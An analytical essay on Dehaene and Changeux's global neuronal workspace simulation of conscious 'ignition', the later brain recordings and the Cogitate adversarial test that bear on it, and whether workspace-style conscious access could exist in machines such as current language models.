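This version of the model has no randomness, so the exact state of every neuron determines the outcome. Dehaene and Changeux looked for a cruder predictor that an experimenter could measure. They tested the mean firing rate, the mean voltage, and the amplitude and phase of the oscillations before the stimulus. Only the phase in area A predicted ignition significantly: ignition was more likely when the stimulus's first spikes arrived while the neurons were already close to firing. The mechanism is plausible, but the statistical evidence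 is weak. The result was significant at p < 0.045, and a standard correction for four tests would require about 0.0125.

As the blink simulations showed, ignition ends because neurons tire. The published constants give a rough idea of how quickly this happens. Each spike adds 0.01 mS/cm² to a conductance that pulls the neuron towards −70 mV, and this addition fades with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. A neuron that fires 50 times a second for 250 milliseconds accumulates about

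0.01 × 50 × 0.2 × (1 − e^(−250/200)) ≈ 0.07 mS/cm².

At a voltage of −50 mV this produces a current of about 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 μA/cm², which more than cancels an arousal current of −1.0. If each spike added less, ignition would last longer. Dehaene and Changeux therefore call the usual duration of 200 to 300 milliseconds only indicative. The only finding they consider general is that a brief stimulus above the threshold produces activity of roughly fixed length.

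### Ignition without a stimulus

The network can also ignite without a stimulus. This spontaneous ignition closely resembles ignition by a stimulus, with the neurons for one of the two contents firing at rates approaching 50 to 100 spikes a second. However, it almost always starts in area D and spreads down to A, the reverse of the order that a stimulus produces.

Between −0.6 and −1.0 this rarely happens. Beyond −1.2 one ignition follows another, and a network with more than two contents moves through them in random order. Dehaene and Changeux compare this to William James's stream of consciousness. They cite recordings in which human brain activity seems to move through stable states of 100 to 200 milliseconds, but admit that nobody had linked these states to what people reported experiencing. The similarity between these durations and the model's is also weak support, since the model's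 duration depends on how quickly its neurons tire.

A random sequence is at best a partial model of thought, because one idea often leads to another in thought and the network has no learned associations that could make one content follow from the last. In a February 2026 lecture, *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, Dehaene derives from the simulation the more modest prediction that a conscious brain at rest should pass through varied long-distance activity patterns, and that this variety should shrink when consciousness is lost. He cites studies by Barttfeld and colleagues and by Demertzi and colleagues as tests of this prediction.

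To find out what happens to a stimulus during spontaneous ignition, Dehaene and Changeux picked one spontaneous ignition of the first content at −1.0 and reran the simulation from the same starting state, which no brain experiment can do. In the reruns, they added a stimulus for the second content at different moments. A stimulus during the ignition produced a short wave through areas A and B, and occasionally C and D, but never ignited the network. Stimuli presented before or after the spontaneous ignition ignited the network normally. When the stimulus came just before, the spontaneous ignition did not occur.

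Spontaneous activity can therefore help or hinder perception. *Assessing Consciousness* describes it as competing with stimuli more often than helping them, whereas Dehaene and Changeux describe it as mostly helpful and say it blocks stimuli only during spontaneous ignition.

### Does this explain inattentional blindness?

Dehaene and Changeux propose that such blocking explains inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something in plain view. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, many people counting basketball passes in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players.

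The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the gorilla was visible for several seconds, while one simulated ignition lasts about a quarter of a second. An object in view for five seconds would outlast about 20 ignitions, and in the simulation a stimulus ignites the network if it arrives once the block has ended. Even if the object had only a 10% chance of igniting the network after each spontaneous ignition, it would do so at some point about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Second, the people in the experiment missed the gorilla because they were attending to the passes, but the simulated block comes from a spontaneous ignition unrelated to any task.

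In their 2005 paper, Dehaene and Changeux acknowledge that laboratory studies give people a task, and they use the simulation to suggest that a spontaneous train of thought could have a similar, temporary effect. At high vigilance the network also ignites in an unbroken series, which could in principle keep an object out of the workspace for longer. However, they did not report presenting a lasting stimulus during such a series, and high vigilance also makes it easier for stimuli to ignite the network. To exclude one object for seconds, the network would need a mechanism that repeatedly favours relevant contents. Dehaene and Changeux say that selecting relevant stimuli requires evaluation systems that this model does not include.

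The simulation is more convincing as an account of brief lapses during daydreaming. It predicts that the distracting thought causes strong prefrontal, parietal and cingulate activity before the stimulus appears, and that the response to the stimulus is then brief and mostly confined to perceptual areas. In 2005 only one brain-imaging study of inattentional blindness directly supported the second prediction. Most of the other evidence came from studies of the attentional blink, in which René Marois and colleagues had found that an unseen picture of a house still activates a brain area specialized for places.

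### Testing all-or-none ignition in brains

The two-humped distribution is the model's most testable result. In *The threshold for conscious report* (2018), van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues looked for the point at which weak signals fail in monkeys. A faint circle appeared for 50 milliseconds on half the trials. After a 450-millisecond delay, the monkey looked either at where the circle had been or at a grey dot that meant "no circle".

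Electrodes recorded activity in V1, V4 (an intermediate visual area) and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Van Vugt and colleagues expressed the activity on missed trials as a percentage of the activity on detected trials of similar contrast. For the faintest circles, this was 46% in V1 and 14% in V4, which means much of the signal was lost early. For the easiest circles, it was 83% in V4 but only 22% in the prefrontal cortex, which means most of the loss came after V4.

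V4 responded at least as strongly to an easily visible circle that the monkey missed as to a faint one that it detected, so activity there could not determine what the monkey would report. Prefrontal activity, however, was higher for detected circles than for missed ones at every contrast. Van Vugt and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a simplified model, based on the 2005 network, that uses one variable for each of five brain regions. Random fluctuations sometimes ignited the model without any stimulus. The researchers propose that false alarms, which the monkeys made on about 5–10% of blank trials, arise in this way.

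The recordings also support the idea that the state of the brain before a stimulus appears affects whether the monkey detects it. A combination of measures, including pupil size, firing rates and how quickly the monkey began the trial, predicted hits and misses with nearly 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Each measure was a weak predictor by itself. The prefrontal result is limited because the recorded neurons help to plan eye movements, and the monkeys answered by moving their eyes.

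Average activity has another problem, which Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, address directly. A steep rise in the average response could mean that more trials ignite, or that every trial responds a little more. The variation between trials can tell these apart. Suppose that a fraction p of trials is in a high state and the rest in a low state, that the two states differ by d, and that each has variance σ². The total variance is then

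σ² + p(1 − p)d²,

which is largest when half of the trials ignite. A response that grows smoothly on every trial has no such peak at the threshold.

Sergent and her colleagues recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes while twenty people listened to vowels in noise at five levels of loudness. In the active session, participants identified each vowel and rated how well they had heard it. Before about 250 milliseconds, a model with a single smooth response fitted best. For most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds, the two-state model had a probability above 95% of being the best of the three candidates, and variability peaked near the hearing threshold. The model was fitted without the participants' answers, but it also predicted which vowels they would say they had heard.

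In the passive session, the same people heard the sounds but had no task involving them. The P300 wave disappeared, while the late activity and the peak in variability remained but shifted to somewhat louder sounds. At random moments participants said what was on their mind, and 19% of their answers were "the sound". Brain activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after a sound predicted these answers. This is the best evidence that the split does not come from the act of reporting, and it counts against the P300 as a marker of conscious access. It is less clear whether the late activity was global. Sergent and her colleagues found frontal sources for it, but concede that these could be an artefact and that the activity may have stayed within the temporal lobes.

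The evidence for the late activity is weaker in vision. In *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people faces followed by a mask after 17 to 83 milliseconds. When participants had to report the faces, they saw 4% of them at a delay of 33 milliseconds, 58% at 50 and 89% at 67. When they instead looked only for green rings, the P3b and the long-lasting activity pattern disappeared, but an earlier signal over the front and centre of the head, at 250 to 290 milliseconds, followed the same steep curve as the reports. By Sergent's argument, a steep curve in the average cannot prove that there are two states. But the experiment suggests that the kind of sustained activity the simulation produces may depend partly on having to use what one sees. Dehaene allows for this in a later lecture, saying that ignition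 should accompany all conscious perception but last longer when a person needs to work with the content.

The strongest evidence against a strict split comes from Dehaene's own group. King, Pescetelli and Dehaene (2016), in *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Brief Maintenance of Seen and Unseen Sensory Information*, recorded the magnetic fields of 20 people's brains while they viewed a striped patch for 17 milliseconds, followed by a mask. A second patch appeared 800 milliseconds after the first, and participants judged which way it was tilted relative to the first. Even when they rated the first patch as completely unseen, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

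King and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell from brain activity whether a patch had been present. During the delay it scored 0.64 for unseen patches and 0.75 for clearly seen ones, where 0.5 is chance. The late activity patterns lasted about 288 milliseconds for unseen patches and about 450 for seen ones. King and his colleagues acknowledge that participants may have very faintly seen some patches they rated "unseen", but still call for a partial revision of theories of awareness.

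In a later lecture, *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience* (February 2026), Dehaene draws the same conclusion from these recordings. He says an all-or-none separation is "true only in first approximation", because an unseen stimulus can pass through nearly all the same stages as a seen one, more weakly and for less time. He now describes ignition as a fast divergence between two paths of brain activity, but still considers Sergent's two-state model a good fit.

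This partly fits the 2005 simulation, in which a stimulus that failed to ignite the network often still sent a pulse as far as area D. The late-stage traces of an unseen patch, which last nearly 300 milliseconds, are harder to explain with the simulation, because without ignition the network's response ends soon after the stimulus does.

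## Whether conscious access could be built into a machine

The simulations suggest an argument about machines:

1. In the brain, conscious access is the ignition of a global workspace.
2. Ignition comes from how neurons connect and respond to one another, and it does not require living tissue.
3. A machine with the same organization would therefore have conscious access.

The simulations bear directly only on the claim about living tissue. Evidence from brains is needed to determine whether conscious access is ignition, and the conclusion also depends on how broadly "conscious access" is defined.

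### From a brain model to a claim about machines

In 2005 Dehaene and Changeux were writing about brains. They called their network "artificial and formal" and wanted to find properties that might not depend on the number of neurons or on the brain's full complexity. They proposed ignition as a minimal mechanism by which a stimulus suddenly gains access to conscious perception, which is a much weaker claim than saying that their program was conscious.

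Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, distinguished three levels of processing. C0 is unconscious computation. C1 is the selection of information for global broadcasting, which makes the information available for further computation and report. It corresponds to conscious access. C2 is self-monitoring, which produces a sense of certainty or error. They argued that the machines of 2017 mostly performed C0 computations, and that C1 and C2 could inspire new designs.

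In his first lecture of February 2026, Dehaene goes further and calls consciousness a "computational property" that engineers could therefore implement in machines. His example is a driver who notices the low-fuel light in a car that is not aware of it. For the car to have C1, the fuel reading would have to reach all its other systems, such as navigation, so that they could use it as the situation required.

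For C2, the machine would also have to learn which modules it has, what each can compute, how fast each works and how likely each is to be right. It would need to detect its own probable errors and then search for another method. The 1998 Stroop network already starts a new search after an error, but the error signal comes from an external reward, so the network does not monitor itself.

### The Cogitate test

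The monkey recordings by van Vugt's group and Sergent's work on variability support a link between ignition and conscious access. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a more mixed result from the largest test of the theory, conducted by the Cogitate Consortium. The consortium's members, who included supporters of both theories and neutral researchers, agreed in advance on the experiment and on which results would count against each side. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

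Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters expect the relevant network to lie mainly at the back of the cortex, whereas workspace theorists emphasize the prefrontal cortex.

Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had recordings of their brains' magnetic fields (MEG), and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each item was clearly visible and faced left, right or forward. Participants watched for two rare targets, such as one particular face and one particular object, so in any block half of the items belonged to categories that did not matter for the task.

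| Question | Workspace prediction | IIT prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Prefrontal cortex as well as the back of the cortex | Mainly the back of the cortex | Both areas revealed the category, but only the back reliably revealed orientation |
| What happens while an item stays visible? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it is visible | A prefrontal burst at the start only; some sites at the back tracked the duration |
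| Which areas become linked? | Prefrontal and category-selective areas, briefly | Category-selective and early visual areas, throughout | The planned measure supported neither; an exploratory one found brief links, including prefrontal ones |

In the intracranial recordings, a classifier could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using signals from the back of the cortex, for roughly as long as the picture was shown. With prefrontal signals, it reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The classifier was trained on trials where the category was irrelevant to the task and still worked on trials where the category was relevant, so the prefrontal signal was not just a product of the task.

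Prefrontal activity revealed much less about other features. It carried no detectable information about which face or object a person saw. For face orientation, only MEG gave a result above chance, at 35% accuracy where chance was 33%, and the signal may have leaked from areas further back. If the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, it should also carry these details. In his later lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene attributes the gap to coarse recordings and cites work in which groups of prefrontal neurons in monkeys distinguished 10 to 15 pictures, even though the animals did not report what they saw. This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the human prefrontal cortex carries the missing details.

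The missing burst at the end is harder to explain by poor measurement. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an item appeared, but none showed the predicted response at both the start and the end. The same analysis found that pattern at 10 electrodes in visual areas. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode, which responded earlier than the theory predicted. Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing burst as the most serious result against workspace theory, because people's experience obviously changes when a blank screen replaces a picture.

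IIT did badly too. Its supporters had predicted sustained synchronization within the back of the cortex, and the researchers did not find it.

### Dehaene's reply

Dehaene accepts that the prediction about the end of the stimulus failed but says it was "NOT a core prediction", because it depends on where people attend. Participants had no reason to notice when a picture disappeared, and he thinks they had probably moved on to other thoughts. He also objects that all the pictures were visible, so the experiment could not separate conscious from unconscious activity. In his view, the sustained response at the back of the cortex is no evidence for IIT, since visual neurons respond selectively even under general anaesthesia.

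Dehaene's condition about attention appeared in print before the results. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, predicts a burst at the end "if this offset is consciously detected". However, the main experiment did not measure whether participants detected the offset, so supporters can explain away any missing burst by saying that nobody noticed the change.

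A 2026 follow-up by Lepauvre, Engeser, Dehaene and Melloni tried to supply one. Participants judged a sound played as a picture appeared or disappeared. If the picture occupied the workspace, they should have responded to the sound more slowly. Their responses were much slower when the picture appeared, even if it required no response, but hardly slower when it disappeared. This supports Dehaene's explanation, although it came after the original prediction had failed.

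Dehaene suggests that the brief prefrontal burst may match how long people were actually conscious of the picture. If so, someone looking at a face for 1.5 seconds might be conscious of it for only a fraction of that time. He accepts this and calls it naive to assume otherwise. But a delay in responding to a sound shows how long a person's decision process is busy, and the two sides dispute, among other things, whether experience stops when that process becomes free.

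### Would the 2005 network respond when a stimulus ends?

The simulation gives little reason to expect a burst when a stimulus ends. With long stimuli, firing stopped when the stimulus did, and Dehaene and Changeux described no second burst. Judging from the equations, this is because the stimulus's direct excitation disappears within milliseconds but the adaptation current fades much more slowly, so the neurons that represented the stimulus are harder to excite than before it appeared. The network also has no column for a blank screen, so there is no new content to ignite.

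The prediction came from a later addition to the theory, which holds that ignition updates the brain's internal model of the world when something unexpected happens. The 2005 network has no such model, so the missing burst is stronger evidence against that addition than against the simulation.

The Cogitate data pose a different problem for the simulation. Prefrontal activity was brief no matter how long the picture was shown, whereas a steady input to the network would probably keep driving its higher areas. Dehaene says workspace theory predicted exactly this brief response, but it does not follow from the 2005 network.

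The Cogitate test has a more basic limitation for the argument about machines, because it examined where each theory locates consciousness in the brain. Ferrante and colleagues explain that they chose this approach because the computational core of each theory is difficult to test directly. A workspace theorist could give the prefrontal cortex a smaller role and keep global broadcasting. This would suit the argument about machines, which have no prefrontal cortex, but would also weaken the support that prefrontal recordings give to the theory. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

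### Ignition from measured connections

Dehaene and Changeux chose the four levels of their network and the connections between them, which left open whether a network with more realistic connections would also ignite. *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the macaque cortex built using measured connections between its areas. Dehaene and Sergent were among the co-authors, so the model develops the same research programme rather than checking it independently.

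In a detection task simulated by Klatzmann and colleagues, activity spread across a network of association areas either fully or not at all. The measured connections determined which areas belonged to this network, so the modellers did not have to designate a workspace by hand. The share of NMDA receptors also affected how long the prefrontal cortex took to ignite.

The model led to the prediction that the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors should be higher in sensory areas than in association areas. The 2005 network already implied something similar, because area A receives top-down NMDA connections from three levels, B from two, C from one and D from none. Measurements of tissue from across the cortex, made with radioactive labels, confirmed the predicted gradient. This is good evidence for the model's account of how the cortex is built, but it does not show that ignition makes anything conscious.

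A machine would need more than the right connections between its units, because ignition in the simulations also depends on receptor speed, neuronal fatigue and the level of arousal. A computer can calculate all three, so none of them obviously requires living tissue.

Birds provide some further support. In his lecture on ignition, Dehaene cites recordings by Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert from crows, whose brains lack the six-layered cortex of mammals. In a version of the monkeys' detection task, the crows' neurons first followed the stimulus and later followed what the bird reported. The mechanism may therefore not need a mammal's cortex, but crows, unlike computers, have brains made of living tissue and share an evolutionary history with mammals.

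A simulation of ignition might lack something that real ignition has, just as a simulated storm produces no rain. Those who think conscious access is a way of handling information can reply that a simulated calculator still gives correct sums. IIT's supporters would reject that comparison because they think consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects inside the hardware, and an ordinary processor running the 2005 program does not have the same causal structure as the network it simulates. The Cogitate experiment did not test this part of IIT, so it gives no reason to prefer either answer.

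### Is a network of 960 neurons conscious?

If ignition is enough for conscious access, the 2005 program already had it, with only 960 simulated neurons. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner raised this problem in general form in 2007 with their small network argument. If a tiny network meets a theory's conditions for consciousness, either the network is conscious or the theory is incomplete. Van Vugt's simplified model makes the problem worse, since it ignites with only five variables.

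Dehaene and Changeux have described several limitations of their network that could serve as replies. The most important, which they describe in *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing* (2011), is that they simulated only part of the workspace and assumed that the winning content would be broadcast to other regions. In the program, areas C and D ignite, but no further processors receive the result. The theory defines information as conscious when many processors can use it, so ignition in this network does not amount to conscious access.

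The network also cannot evaluate or report a stimulus. Dehaene and Changeux do not answer the objection by pointing to the lack of report, but that answer follows from their definition of access.

The lack of self-monitoring is a weaker objection. Dehaene and Changeux left self-monitoring for future work in 2011, and the 2017 paper treats it as C2, a kind of consciousness separate from C1. A network could therefore have C1 without C2.

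These replies work for the 2005 program, but a larger program would raise the same problem. Suppose a programmer added 100 columns of the same kind for memory, speech, movement and evaluation. The network would then have 108 columns of 120 neurons each, or 12,960 neurons, which an ordinary laptop could simulate. Workspace theory sets no minimum for the number of processors or their sophistication. Its supporters would have to accept that the enlarged program has conscious access or specify what it still lacks. Accepting this is not absurd if "access" means only that one piece of information becomes available to many processes, but it is much harder to accept if "access" means that the program sees something.

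### Access and experience

Block's distinction between experience and access matters more for machines than for people. In their 2006 classification, Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues call a stimulus "subliminal" if it is too weak to become conscious, and "preconscious" if it is strong enough but the person's attention is elsewhere, as with a missed second target in the attentional blink. Dehaene notes that Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme dispute the preconscious category because they think people may experience such stimuli without being able to report them.

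Lamme proposes that feedback loops within the visual areas may be enough for experience. If he is right, a machine could have experiences without any global workspace. Block's distinction also allows that a machine could make information available to all its parts and experience nothing.

Dehaene and Changeux reply that consciousness is unified and involves a single ignited state linking distant areas. They also rely on Dehaene and Naccache's view that global availability is what people subjectively experience as a conscious state. In 2011, Dehaene and Changeux wrote that Dehaene and Naccache "postulate" this. The word is accurate because a simulation can show how information becomes globally available, but not that availability and experience are the same thing.

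In *Conscious machines*, Carter and colleagues (2018) made a similar complaint about the 2017 paper, arguing that the important question is whether machines consciously perceive colours and sounds or feel emotions. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider had left that question to their last paragraph and called it beyond the paper's scope. This restriction is reasonable for research on people, who can usually say whether they saw something, but for a machine the step from access to experience rests entirely on the postulate.

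### The AI systems of 2026

In the same February 2026 lecture, Dehaene says that current machines rely on "modular, special-purpose programs and databases", so one program may have information that the others lack. This describes a car's electronics well but is out of date for leading AI systems. A single general-purpose model can now translate, write software, interpret images and work on mathematical proofs, and it can use the same information from its input in all of these tasks. Some separation remains when several AI agents work together, because each has only the information the others send it or store in a shared place.

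Such a model has much of the flexibility that Dehaene associates with C1, but that does not mean it has a workspace. The theory also requires contents to compete for a limited capacity, and the simulations need feedback from higher levels to lower ones. When Dehaene and Changeux removed the top-down connections from their network, ignition disappeared and only an upward wave of activity remained. A single pass through a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, resembles that wave. Information passes upward through a series of layers to produce each word or part of a word, and higher layers send nothing back to lower ones during this step.

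A language model has a loop on a larger scale, because it takes in each word it has produced before it generates the next. All later processing can use this text, so it might serve partly as a workspace. But the model can draw on thousands of earlier words at once, which seems quite different from a system that holds one content at a time.

Researchers could adapt Sergent's method to look for ignition in an AI model, since the method does not depend on what the model reports. They could present a piece of information at several strengths and check whether the model's internal activity splits into two states near a threshold. They would also need to show that the stronger state makes the information available to many unrelated tasks, because a simple on-off switch also has two states.

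Asking the model would be much less informative. Language models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, so a model can produce similar descriptions whether or not it has anything like a workspace.
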